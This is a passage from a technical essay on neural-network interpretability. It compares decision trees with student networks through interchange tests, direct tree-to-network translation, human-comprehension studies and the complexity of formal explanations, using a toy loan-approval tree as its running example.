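When there are very many wrong candidates, most of them must therefore fail, so a pass is more informative than in ordinary probing. The running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the tree. If the inputs aren't uniformly random, it also grows polynomially with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. At depth 15, 2^r is already 32,768. Without access to the hidden activity, the general problem is NP-hard.

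Boix-Adserà generated five random trees with 100 binary inputs at each depth from 2 to 5, and trained a network on each tree's answers. For depths 2 and 3, the extracted trees were correct on all inputs once the search kept 50 conjunctions per level. For depth 5, they were correct on 69% to 81% of inputs when the search kept 10 conjunctions per level, and on 97% to 100% when it kept 1,000. The larger search used about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of what an exhaustive search would need.

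These networks were not trained on turns, yet the tree could still be rebuilt from their activity. This is encouraging for DSM-Tree, but it also weakens the case that training on turns is necessary to get tree-like features. The setting was unusually favourable, though, because the inputs were independent, so no variable could substitute for another, and each network had at least 100,000 training examples. DSM-Tree's students learn deeper trees with numerical thresholds, mostly from far fewer cases.

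Readable conjunctions also don't show that the network uses the tree's individual tests. The two detectors in the earlier example are conjunctions along paths of the loan tree, yet their layer fails the interchange test for income. For a DSM-Tree student, the teacher is already known, so one could skip the search, fit a probe for each of the teacher's paths, and count how many succeed.

In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) extend the theory to algorithms that apply a small decision tree repeatedly at every node of a graph. One such algorithm passes information from neighbour to neighbour to find which nodes are reachable. They extract a graph neural network, which has the repetition built in, because an ordinary tree for the whole computation can be enormous. Even a tree that only decides whether two nodes are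 connected in at most two steps needs a number of leaves that grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

Their guarantee is much narrower than the original. The running time is polynomial in 2^(nrl), for a graph of n nodes, a small tree of depth r and l rounds of repetition. Their experiments used six nodes, six rounds and depths up to 5, and at depth 5 this quantity is 2^180. Le and Weber accept that the method is efficient only for graphs of fixed size, few rounds and shallow trees.

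The experimental results are weaker too:

| Depth of the small tree | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy of the extracted algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 74–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 90–91% |
| 4 | 88% | 63–68% |
| 5 | 79% | 66–69% |

At depth 2, the largest search probed every candidate and the result was still only 76%, so an incomplete search can't explain the shortfall. The cause may be the second phase, where Le and Weber had to replace the exact calculation with sampling, or the encoding itself. With a tight limit on the weights, their probes had average errors of 1.94 at depth 2 and 1.27 at depth 3. If these are mean squared errors, a probe with all its weights at zero would have done better, with an error of at most 1. The experiment therefore gives little support to the assumption that networks encode such features with small weights.

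### Training for the tree's structure

A researcher can also train the network to have the tree's structure, instead of searching for it afterwards. Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention training does this by using the interchange test as a training loss. The researcher first assigns a group of hidden units to each intermediate variable of a known procedure. At each training step, the network runs on a base input and a source input, and the algorithm copies the assigned units' values from the source run into the base run. Gradient descent then moves the output towards what the procedure would give after the same swap. In the network that checks for two 1s, a single update raised the interchange accuracy from 81.25% to 100%. The failed swap described above now gives a weighted total of 1.08, which is above the threshold of 0.95.

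If the loss is zero for all pairs of inputs, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, so matching swaps in the two always have matching effects. A loss of zero therefore guarantees something about the network's internal computation, which a loss on turns can't do.

For the loan student, one might assign 20 units in the first hidden layer to the income test. Training would include the pair from the earlier table, with those 20 units copied and "left" as the target for level 1. To get this target from the teacher, one forces the result at the root and lets the base applicant continue from node B. DSM-Tree's loss never includes such a mixture of two applicants.

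Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. One is much like the loan tree, in that one fact determines which other fact matters. The input is a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: the top right if it is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. On all three tasks, interchange training gave better results than data augmentation or multi-task training, both on new kinds of input and on interchange tests.

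The comparison with multi-task training is the most relevant to DSM-Tree. In multi-task training, a network also learns to predict a procedure's intermediate values as extra outputs, but the training doesn't make the final output depend on them. Similarly, DSM-Tree trains the student to output the turn at level 0, but doesn't make its turn at level 1 depend on that result.

The method would be harder to apply to a tree of depth 15. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses it to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that the results can depend on how units are assigned. A deep tree may have hundreds of node tests to assign to the 256 units in each layer. Few cases reach any one deep node, so most random pairs of cases would provide no training for its test. One could start with the top three or four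 levels, whose tests affect the most cases.

### Whether the tests single out one mechanism

An interchange test can show that a description fits a network, but other descriptions may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this as a problem of identifiability, which means that only one explanation fits the evidence.

Two networks could imitate the loan tree's path but compute it differently. One could use the income result to choose which test to run next, while the other runs both tests and uses the income result to choose between their results. Swapping the income result would change the branch taken in the same way in both networks. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the hidden activity for low-income applicants contains the debt result, which the first network would never have computed for them.

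Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more serious objection. Every interchange test needs a map that matches hidden activity to variables. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, this is because hidden activity often still contains enough information to work out the input. A powerful map could recover the income, savings and debt from the student's first hidden layer, carry out the tree's tests, and translate any swapped result back into activity that produces the required turn. The student would then pass the interchange test even if it didn't carry out the tree's tests itself.

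The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can pick out a weighted sum of units but can't run a decision tree of their own. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that most work in the field does this, based on the linear representation hypothesis. But they object that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. The restriction can also produce false negatives, because a student that stored its income result in a non-linear form would fail the test even if it used the result correctly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory partly as a protection against "just-so" stories about networks, but how well it protects against them depends on how the map is limited.

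This calls for care, but the tests are still worth using. Boix-Adserà caps the weights, which is a stricter limit than linearity alone, and proves that only a limited number of conjunctions can meet it. In interchange training, the researcher chooses the units in advance, which rules out searching afterwards for a map that gives a favorable result.

Two controls would help in testing an existing DSM-Tree student. The first is to fit the same kind of map between the tree and an untrained copy of the student. The second is to fit it between the trained student and a rival description, such as the one with two detectors. If the tree fits the trained student much better than it fits the untrained copy, and better than the rival fits the trained student, the map alone probably doesn't explain the fit. Even then, the finding would apply only to that student, because another training run could produce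 the same turns through different internal states.

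## Networks built from a tree by direct translation

Anyone who has a decision tree can write its thresholds and branches directly into a neural network's weights. The resulting network gives the same answer as the tree for every input, without any training.

### The loan tree as a network

The translated network has two hidden layers. The first has one unit for each node test. Each unit reads one variable, subtracts the threshold, and outputs +1 if the result is zero or more and −1 if it is negative:

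s₁ = sign(income − 40)  s₂ = sign(savings − 5)  s₃ = sign(debt − 20)

A value of −1 therefore means a left turn at that node and +1 means a right turn. The second layer has one unit for each leaf. A leaf unit outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. For the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10, the three signs are −1, +1 and −1, which gives these totals:

| Leaf | Formula for the total | Applicant's total | Answer at the leaf |
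|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | −s₁ − s₂ − 1.5 | −1.5 | refuse |
| left, right | −s₁ + s₂ − 1.5 | 0.5 | grant |
| right, left | s₁ − s₃ − 1.5 | −1.5 | grant |
| right, right | s₁ + s₃ − 1.5 | −3.5 | refuse |

Only the "left, right" unit has a positive total. The output unit adds the values of the two "grant" leaves, 1 + 0 = 1, which means the loan is granted.

The same method works at any depth. In *Neural Random Forests*, Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016) set the constant in each leaf unit to ½ minus the number of turns on the path. If all the turns match, the total is ½. Each mismatch lowers it by 2, so even one makes it negative. For each input, exactly one leaf unit is active, and it identifies the complete path.

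This network has 23 weights and constants, compared with about 77,000 in DSM-Tree's student. Its output fidelity and path fidelity are both 100% for every possible applicant, not just those who resemble the bank's records. It can't use debt in place of income, because the income unit has no connection to debt.

The network passes the interchange test that the student with two detectors failed. If we replace the applicant's s₁ with the +1 from someone with a high income, the "right, left" unit activates, as the tree predicts. If the applicant's debt is 30 instead of 10, the same replacement activates "right, right", which is also correct.

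The translation copies everything about the tree except the order of its tests. Biau and colleagues point out that the first layer evaluates every node, including those off the path.

Network size is less of a problem for small datasets. A complete tree of depth 15 would need 32,767 node units and 32,768 leaf units, but a tree can't have more leaves than training cases, so one grown on the 1,000 cases of German Credit would need fewer than 2,000 units in total. For datasets of that size, Ramachandran and Sra could have translated the teacher instead of training a student to imitate it.

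### From entropy nets to Hummingbird

Sethi introduced this kind of translation in 1990 under the name "entropy net". At the time, researchers had to guess how many layers and units a network needed, and a tree could supply both numbers. According to Li and colleagues, Sethi's network had a "partitioning" layer for the node tests, an "ANDing" layer for the leaves and an "ORing" layer that joined the leaves with the same answer. He then replaced the hard step functions with smooth curves and trained every layer except the first. This was meant to make the network less sensitive to a mistake at a single node than the tree, which can't correct one further down the path.

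Li and colleagues explain that this approach lost its appeal because it always produces a three-layer network, and better ways of designing and initialising deep networks became available.

Biau and colleagues returned to the idea as a way to improve random forests. They translated every tree in a forest into a small network, then trained the networks further on the original data. They hoped the forest would give the networks a good starting point on datasets too small for ordinary networks.

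The Hummingbird compiler has the more practical purpose of running trained trees on software and hardware designed for neural networks. Nakandala, Saur and colleagues (2020) describe three ways of doing this in *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving*. One is nearly the same as the construction above, with three matrix multiplications in place of the three layers. This method performs every node test, so the work grows exponentially with the depth of a full tree.

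Another method, TreeTraversal, does follow the tree's order. It stores each node's variable, threshold and two children in lists, and tracks which node each case has reached. For our applicant, it looks up the root, compares 38 with 40 and moves to node A. It then compares 8 with 5 and moves to the "grant" leaf, so the debt test never runs. This copies the tree's mechanism as well as its answers, but it is essentially the original program written with a neural network library's lookup operations. The third method is a variant of TreeTraversal that pads the tree until all its leaves are at the same depth, which lets it calculate each child's position instead of looking it up.

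Nakandala and colleagues found the matrix method faster for shallow trees or small batches of cases, and the traversal methods faster for deep trees and large batches. On their largest dataset, a forest of 500 trees took 1,320 seconds with standard software on an ordinary processor and 5.2 seconds with Hummingbird on a graphics chip, though much of the speedup comes from the chip.

Even these translations aren't exact in practice, because computers round numbers. Nakandala and colleagues ran 18 experiments and found that the compiled and original outputs matched within a very small tolerance in nine of them. In the worst case, 0.8% of records differed. A bank that needs identical decisions should check the compiled version on its own data, especially for applicants very close to a threshold.

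### What further training changes

Hummingbird leaves the tree as it is. Sethi, like Biau and colleagues, wanted to improve the tree through gradient descent, which requires smooth curves instead of steps. Biau and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent, which rises gradually from −1 to +1, with a "contrast" setting that controls its steepness. They set the contrast to 100 for the node units, making them almost as sharp as steps, and to 1 for the leaf units, so that a stronger training signal reaches the first layer.

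This softening changes the output before training begins. If the leaf units' curves run from 0 to 1, our applicant's "left, right" unit outputs 0.73 instead of 1, and the "right, left" unit outputs 0.05 instead of 0. The total for "grant" falls from 1 to 0.78. The applicant now belongs partly to several leaves, so no single path fully accounts for the answer.

Training can then change what the units mean. The mildest change is a new threshold. If the income unit ends up computing 1.1 × income − 42.9, it now tests whether income is below 39, and someone could correct the label by dividing 42.9 by 1.1.

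A new connection does more damage to a unit's label. Suppose the income unit gains a weight on debt and computes income − 0.5 × debt − 35. For applicants with a debt of 10, it still switches at an income of 40. But an applicant with an income of 38 and no debt now gets a total of +3 and counts as having a high income. The label "income below 40" no longer describes the unit, and neither would any other income threshold, because the income at which the unit switches now depends on debt.

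Training can also make units lose their meaning without adding connections or changing thresholds. Suppose it changes the "left, right" unit from −s₁ + s₂ − 1.5 to −0.4 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ − 1.5. With savings of 5 or more, the unit's total is now 0.9 for low incomes and 0.1 for high ones, so it is active at any income. An applicant with income 55, savings 8 and debt 30 activates both this unit and "right, right". The three node tests are unchanged, but the network no longer combines them as the tree does, so its "grant" output is 1 for an applicant the tree would refuse.

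Biau and colleagues compared two kinds of training. The sparse version could adjust only the connections that came from the tree, while the fully connected version could also add new ones. The table shows the average error over ten runs (root mean squared error, lower is better) when they trained each tree's network separately:

| Dataset | Original forest | Sparse training | Fully connected training |
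|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 3.44 | 3.28 | 3.20 |
| Housing | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.34 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Forest Fires | 95.47 | 68.51 | 54.47 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 45.63 | 40.70 | 37.12 |
| Concrete | 8.39 | 7.42 | 6.28 |
| Protein | 5.06 | 4.82 | 4.82 |

Both versions beat the forest on every dataset, though Biau and colleagues kept the forest's predictions whenever training failed to improve the error on a separate validation set, which makes the result slightly less impressive. The Forest Fires results also varied enormously between runs, but the gains on Concrete and Protein are large compared with their variation.

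Adding new connections, which gives up the tree's structure, more than doubled the improvement on the Concrete dataset but added nothing on Protein. Other methods can also improve on a forest. BART, a statistical method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets.

Biau and colleagues suggest that sparse training keeps some of the tree's interpretability, which is plausible because each node unit still takes only one variable as input. But they measured only the change in error, and don't report how far the thresholds moved or how often the trained units still gave the same results as the tree's tests.

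Turning the curves back into steps after training would make each node unit's output a definite left or right again, but it might undo some of the gain in accuracy, because gradient descent optimized the weights for the curves. Biau and colleagues don't report results for such networks, so how much accuracy would be lost is unknown.

Other methods use the tree only as a starting point. DJINN, from *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees* (2017), lays out a network's connections along the tree's paths but draws their weights at random. It also adds units so that training can correct the tree's mistakes. In *TreePIN²* (2026), the starting weights encode information from a fitted tree, and the trained networks beat the tree's average validation performance on eleven tasks.

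### CoExplain and rules that users can edit

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, which uses translation to let people change a model by rewriting its explanation. The team designed it after watching 14 people write decision rules by hand. Most of them preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, but they had trouble choosing thresholds.

A CoExplain user draws a decision tree as a flowchart, and the system turns it into a network. Each node test gets two units, one for each outcome. For "income below 40", one unit computes sigmoid(40 − income) and the other computes sigmoid(income − 40). For our applicant they output 0.88 and 0.12. Later units combine two conditions p and q along a path using

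p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

and the output units add up the paths that lead to the same answer, with a maximum of 1. The applicant's low income (0.88) and adequate savings (0.95) give 0.83 for the path "left, right". The path "right, left" contributes another 0.12, so "grant" gets 0.95 and "refuse" gets 0.

This conversion, which Chen and colleagues describe as exact, is exact only with hard steps. The tree grants a loan to an applicant with income 39.8, savings 5.2 and debt 30. For the same applicant, the sigmoids give 0.55 for low income, 0.45 for high income, 0.55 for adequate savings and nearly 1 for high debt. The correct path, low income and adequate savings, gets 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, while "right, right" gets 0.45, so the softened network refuses the loan. Steeper sigmoids would make such errors rarer, but some applicants close to the thresholds would still get the wrong answer.

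Users can then ask the system to improve their rules in two ways. One, threshold enhancement, trains only the constants in the first layer, which hold the thresholds. Users can also lock individual thresholds. Sethi's method did the reverse, training everything except the first layer. Threshold enhancement preserves how the tests combine, but the two units for a test could end up with different thresholds if their constants moved independently. If the "below" unit moved to 41 and the "or more" unit to 39, an income of 40 would count as both low and high.

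Topology enhancement trains all the weights, including those of spare units that the system adds with weights of zero. The training loss has three parts:

loss = error on the data + λ_b × difference in answers + λ_t × difference in structure

The second part compares the new tree's answers with those of the user's tree. The third is based on the number of node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Gradient descent can't use this number directly, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to predict it from the network's weights. Users set λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. In this mode, changes to protected rules carry a higher penalty but are still possible.

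After training, CoExplain gets the new rules by using CART to grow a fresh tree on the network's answers, the usual way to distill a network into a tree, rather than by reading them off the weights. In the user study, these trees gave the same answers as the networks in 97.5% of cases for predicting income, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. The rules shown on the screen therefore gave a different answer from the network about one time in thirty. This is the closest available measurement of what is lost in returning from a trained soft network to a hard tree, though CoExplain grows a new tree instead of just sharpening the old one.

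The study had 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, recruited through a university. Fifteen could only read the rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's enhancements. Participants received guideline rules based on one part of the data, while the original model had learned from a different part, so the two disagreed by design. For 20 cases in each task, participants predicted the model's answer before and after seeing its rules:

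| Task | Read only, before and after | Edit by hand, before and after | CoExplain, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, 77.1% | 80.6%, 87.5% | 81.4%, 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, 61.9% | 82.5%, 89.6% | 80.6%, 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, 74.4% | 89.2%, 92.8% | 84.4%, 93.9% |

Both editing groups did much better than the readers and did not differ significantly from each other. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people remember what they produce better than what they only read. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

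However, the readers predicted a model trained on unfamiliar data, whereas the editors predicted models built from their own rules. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from editing and how much from having a model that already matched the participant's beliefs.

Editing also made the model less accurate on the data the original had learned from. Accuracy there was 78.9% for the read-only model, 59.8% after editing by hand and 69.9% with CoExplain. On the data behind the guidelines, editing raised accuracy from 49.5% to 71.4% by hand and 75.7% with CoExplain. CoExplain's clearest advantage over editing by hand was the effort it saved, since participants spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing instead of 7.2.

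Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested changes, but not always happily. One was confused when the system swapped the order of age and cholesterol, and another objected that it had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house price rules. Such changes alter the paths and the stated reasons, though they may barely affect the answers.

The trees in the study had at most four levels and 16 leaves, which kept them easy to read. Chen and colleagues calculate that a full tree of depth 10 could require a network of 20,460 units, and they expect that people would need a way to divide such a model into parts before editing it.

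### Training a network that remains a tree

Another option is to design the network so that training can't change what its units mean. *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) does this without starting from an existing tree. Its network sorts each variable into ranges, and training adjusts only the cut points between the ranges and the answers assigned to each combination of ranges. The unit for income never gets a connection to debt, so people can read the network as a decision tree whatever values training produces.

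With a single cut point at 40, the network scores an income of x as x for the low range and 2x − 40 for the high range. Our applicant's income of 38 gives scores of 38 and 36, which a softmax function turns into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing the scores by a small "temperature" first makes the split sharper, and at a temperature of 0.1 the low range's share is almost 1. The network then multiplies the shares for every combination of ranges. At a temperature of 1, the result for "low income, adequate savings, low debt" is 0.88 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.84.

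This design always tests every variable, so the loan problem has eight such combinations, although the loan tree needs only four leaves. German Credit, with 20 variables, would have over a million. For datasets with more than 12 variables, Yang and colleagues therefore combined ten small trees, each using ten randomly chosen variables, and acknowledged that this gives up interpretability.

The design's restrictions also reduced its accuracy. Across 14 datasets, an ordinary decision tree had the best score on seven, counting ties, and the new model on five. On Covertype, which has 54 variables, the combined model reached 49.0% and the ordinary tree 93.9%. On German Credit, the combined model reached 70.5% and the tree 66.5%, but always answering "good" would do about as well as the combined model.

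A readable network of this kind can base its predictions on different variables from a conventional tree. On Haberman's Survival, a dataset with three variables, the conventional tree relied most on a variable that the network didn't use in any of its ten training runs. The network was still more accurate, at 70.9% against 66.1% for the tree.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* points out that the network's splits also remain soft unless they are hardened in an extra step. Yang and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the temperature during training, so that the network is close to a hard tree by the end. They don't report how much accuracy changes when the remaining softness is removed.

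### How much of the tree survives

Direct translation guarantees agreement with the tree on every input, which no amount of testing can establish for a student that learned by imitation. The proof is in the weights, which anyone can check against the tree line by line. Once training starts, how much of this guarantee remains depends on which weights can change:

| What training can change | Example | What the design still guarantees |
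|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hummingbird | The tree's answers and paths, apart from rounding errors |
| Only the thresholds | CoExplain's threshold enhancement | Each node unit tests its original variable, and later units combine the tests as before |
| Everything after the first layer | Entropy nets | The node units keep their original variables and thresholds |
| All of the tree's own connections | Sparse neural random forests | Each node unit reads only its original variable |
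| All connections, including new ones | Fully connected neural random forests, CoExplain's topology enhancement | None of the above |

In every row but the first, the smooth curves also weaken the guarantee, because cases near a threshold can get a different answer than they would from a hard tree with the same thresholds.

A network in the last row may still behave much like its tree, especially after little training. But anyone relying on the old labels would have to test them, as with DSM-Tree's student, by varying the inputs and swapping hidden activity. These tests would be easier to set up here, because the translation shows which unit originally stood for which node. That mapping would also make it easy to add interchange intervention training, which penalises units that stop playing their original role.

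## What people and checking programs can do with a tree but not with its student

People use a transparent model in at least three ways. They work out its answers by hand, study its parts to see what each one does, and prove facts about it, for example that it grants a loan to everyone with savings of 5 or more and debt below 20. The loan tree supports all three uses. A tree with hundreds of nodes doesn't support them all equally well, so what a bank loses by replacing its tree with a student network depends on the tree.

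### Working out answers and understanding parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can go through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

A person can work out the loan tree's answer with two comparisons, and each node is a short statement about income, savings or debt. DSM-Tree's student carries out about 75,000 multiplications to predict a single turn. At ten seconds each, these would take a person more than 200 hours, and the next level requires the same work again. The student's hidden units also have no descriptions.

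But a test can be readable without being meaningful. Lipton notes that a decomposable model needs inputs that people can interpret individually, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered variables. DSM-Tree's teacher for the Digits dataset presumably tests the brightness of single pixels. Anyone can check such a test, but it hardly explains why an image shows a 7.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the computation needed for one prediction, because a tree can grow much faster than its paths do. A tree of depth 15 needs at most 15 comparisons per case but can have up to 32,768 leaves. Real trees are smaller. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to neural networks that steer simulated drones. Their trees of depth 15 each had about 1,800 internal nodes,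 enough to fill 45 pages at 40 tests to a page. They trained each tree on 100,000 examples, so DSM-Tree's teachers are probably smaller, at least on datasets like German Credit, which has only 1,000 applicants.

A person could follow one case through a 45-page tree in a few minutes but couldn't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton concludes that trees aren't intrinsically interpretable and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact network. The toy loan network is compact in this sense, since it has two hidden units and a person can work through all of it in a minute or two, but the student, with 512 hidden units, is too large for that. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares several types of readable model, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

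### How people cope with larger trees

Experiments with people have used far smaller trees than DSM-Tree's teachers are likely to be. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The tasks included classifying a case and checking a statement against the tree. The researchers recorded how long each answer took and whether it was correct, and asked people how hard they found each question.

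The depth of the deepest leaf that someone had to reach to answer the question had the strongest influence, more than the number of leaves or the number of branches at each node. This is fairly good news for large trees, because the answer for one applicant depends on only one path. But the deepest questions in the survey went down seven levels, about half the depth of DSM-Tree's longest possible paths.

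Trees may not be the easiest format to read. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared trees with rules and with decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one row. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience with these formats. They classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent, and the results favoured the tables. The loan tree could be converted into a table of four rows, but a drone tree would need about 1,800.

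A bank could also choose a tree that is easier for people to understand. In experiments in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned to use trees to identify patients who needed further tests for suspected cancer. Their understanding of a tree was related to its characteristics, so the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to select trees. Selecting trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification on a second dataset, about Crohn's disease.

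None of these studies shows how well people can use a tree with 1,000 leaves, and the trees in CoExplain's user study had at most 16 leaves. People can surely still follow a single path of 15 comparisons, but they would probably need a program to find a general pattern across the whole tree or to compare two such trees.

### Tests that a path doesn't need

A path can be true in every detail and still be a poor explanation, because some of its tests may make no difference to the answer. Suppose a bank refers an application to a manager if the applicant has missed a payment, is self-employed or has recently moved. A tree for this rule has four leaves:

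| Path | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| left | missed a payment | refer |
| right, left | no missed payment, self-employed | refer |
| right, right, left | no missed payment, not self-employed, recently moved | refer |
| right, right, right | no missed payment, not self-employed, not recently moved | approve |

For an applicant who has recently moved but meets neither of the other two criteria, the path lists three conditions. Only the move matters, because the bank refers everyone who has recently moved. An applicant who read all three conditions as reasons for the referral might even think that a clean payment record had counted against them.

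Reordering the tests only changes which applicant gets a path with unnecessary tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that every tree for a rule of the form "at least one of these m facts is true" has a path with m tests on which a single fact is enough to determine the answer. With 15 facts, that path includes 14 tests that aren't needed to explain the answer.

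The loan tree has no redundant tests. Without its income condition, the rule "income below 40, savings 5 or more" would also cover an applicant with income 55, savings 8 and debt 30, whom the tree refuses. But most real trees do have redundant tests. Izza and colleagues grew trees on 67 datasets with two programs and found redundant variables on an average of 32.1% of paths with one program and 46.9% with the other. They also found redundancy in 55% to 75% of the paths in published trees that other researchers had optimised for small size, and in all 24 example trees they list from textbooks and papers.

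Their deeper trees give some idea of what to expect at depth 15. In a tree of depth 17, one path of 16 tests needed only eight variables to guarantee its answer, and a path of 14 needed five or six. In a tree of depth 12, a path of ten tests had 39 minimal explanations, each with two to four variables. The explanations may use fewer variables than the paths have tests partly because deep trees test the same variable more than once.

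A program can remove the unnecessary conditions by testing them one at a time. In the method from *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), the program lets one variable on the path take any value and checks whether the input can now reach a leaf with a different answer. If it can't, the program drops the variable for good and tries the next. For the applicant who has recently moved, it drops the missed payments and the self-employment but keeps the move, because without that condition the applicant could reach "approve". In the later experiments, finding an explanation usually took a few milliseconds.

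Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This seems too harsh, because a program can shorten any path almost instantly, but their work shows that the raw path isn't the best explanation a tree can provide.

Shortened explanations are riskier for the student than for the tree. "The bank refers everyone who has recently moved" covers many more people than the full path does, including recent movers who are self-employed and have missed payments. The tree's structure guarantees that it refers all of them. The student may match the tree on every recent mover in the records and still approve a new one with an unusual combination of facts.

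### Questions that a program can answer

Other questions about a tree are also easy for a program to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard four of them are for models with yes-or-no inputs. The multilayer networks it covers use ReLU units, as DSM-Tree's student does.

| Question | Loan example | Tree | Multilayer network |
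|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts flip the answer? | Could a refused applicant get the loan by changing one fact? | P | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the answer? | Are low income and low savings enough for a refusal? | P | coNP-complete |
| Can k or fewer of the applicant's facts guarantee the answer? | Is any single fact enough for this refusal? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
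| How many cases with these facts get a "yes"? | How many combinations with low income lead to a loan? | P | #P-complete |

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a changed fact that turns a refusal into a loan, but finding one may take much longer. For a problem in coNP, a program can quickly check a counterexample. For example, one applicant with low income and low savings who gets a loan disproves the claim that these facts guarantee a refusal.

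Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed set of facts can require solving a coNP problem. Solving a #P problem means counting the solutions, not just deciding whether one exists. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. No known method solves any of the complete problems in the table quickly on every input.

The first question is easier to answer for a tree than for a network. The loan tree refuses an applicant with income 38, savings 3 and debt 10. A program can go through the "grant" leaves and count how many of the applicant's values break the conditions on each path. The applicant would need only higher savings to reach the leaf at "left, right", or only a higher income to reach the leaf at "right, left", so one change is enough. A computer can do this check in almost no time, even for a tree with 1,801 leaves. A network has no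 list of leaves, so a program may have to search a very large number of combinations of inputs.

These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to check. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million combinations, and a computer could run all of them through DSM-Tree's student in seconds. If each input could take ten values, there would be 10²⁰, far too many to try. Farooq and Iqbal mention two tools, Reluplex and DeepPoly, that can verify single neural networks without trying every combination. A student with 512 hidden units may be small enough for such tools, at least for simple claims such as "the student always turns left at the root when income is below 37".

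The results also concern multilayer networks in general, not networks that imitate a known tree. A multilayer network translated directly from the loan tree gives the same answers as the tree, so all four questions are as easy for the network as for the tree. DSM-Tree's user also has the teacher and could use it to answer the questions, but has no proof that the student agrees with it everywhere. Proving agreement is a coNP problem, since a single applicant on whom the two differ disproves it.

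Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the right definition of interpretability. It doesn't measure how easily people understand a model, and its ranking of models depends on the question. A network without hidden layers is easier than a tree for finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees an answer, but harder for counting cases. They also found evidence that shallower networks are easier than much deeper ones, but the difficulties in the table already appear in networks with only a few layers, so making the student shallower would help little.

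### Newer kinds of explanation

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "even if your debt rose to 30, you would still get the loan", which is true of the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10. It shows that finding how many facts can change without changing the answer is as hard as finding the smallest change that flips it. The first task is therefore also easy for trees and hard for multilayer networks.

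*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the analysis from single predictions to the whole model. One question about the whole model is which variables are enough to determine every applicant's answer. For the loan tree, all three are needed, because each affects the answer for at least one applicant. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that strict explanations of a whole model often include nearly every variable and therefore tell people little.

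A common remedy is to accept explanations that hold with high probability, but these can be hard to find even for a tree. Suppose each of the three facts in the loan tree is true for half of all applicants, independently of the others. The tree grants loans to 75% of applicants with debt below 20, but to only 50% of those who also have an income below 40, because the decision then depends on their savings.

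Both facts are true of the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10, but adding the second makes the explanation of the "grant" worse. So a program can't rely on dropping facts one at a time, as it can when an explanation must guarantee the decision. According to Bassan and colleagues, finding a probable explanation that contains no smaller one is NP-hard for trees.

Averaging over all applicants removes this obstacle, because knowing more facts never lowers the average probability. Bassan and colleagues show that a program can find such an average explanation for a tree in polynomial time. If the average covers only a fixed dataset, a program can do this in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network.

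This is encouraging, but a fixed dataset can hide that the student uses debt instead of income. If low income and low debt always go together in the records, an explanation that names income has the same average probability as one that names debt, whichever variable the student uses.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews results on how hard it is to compute the smallest changes that flip an answer and "even if" statements. It notes that the difficulty is still unknown for many combinations of model and explanation.

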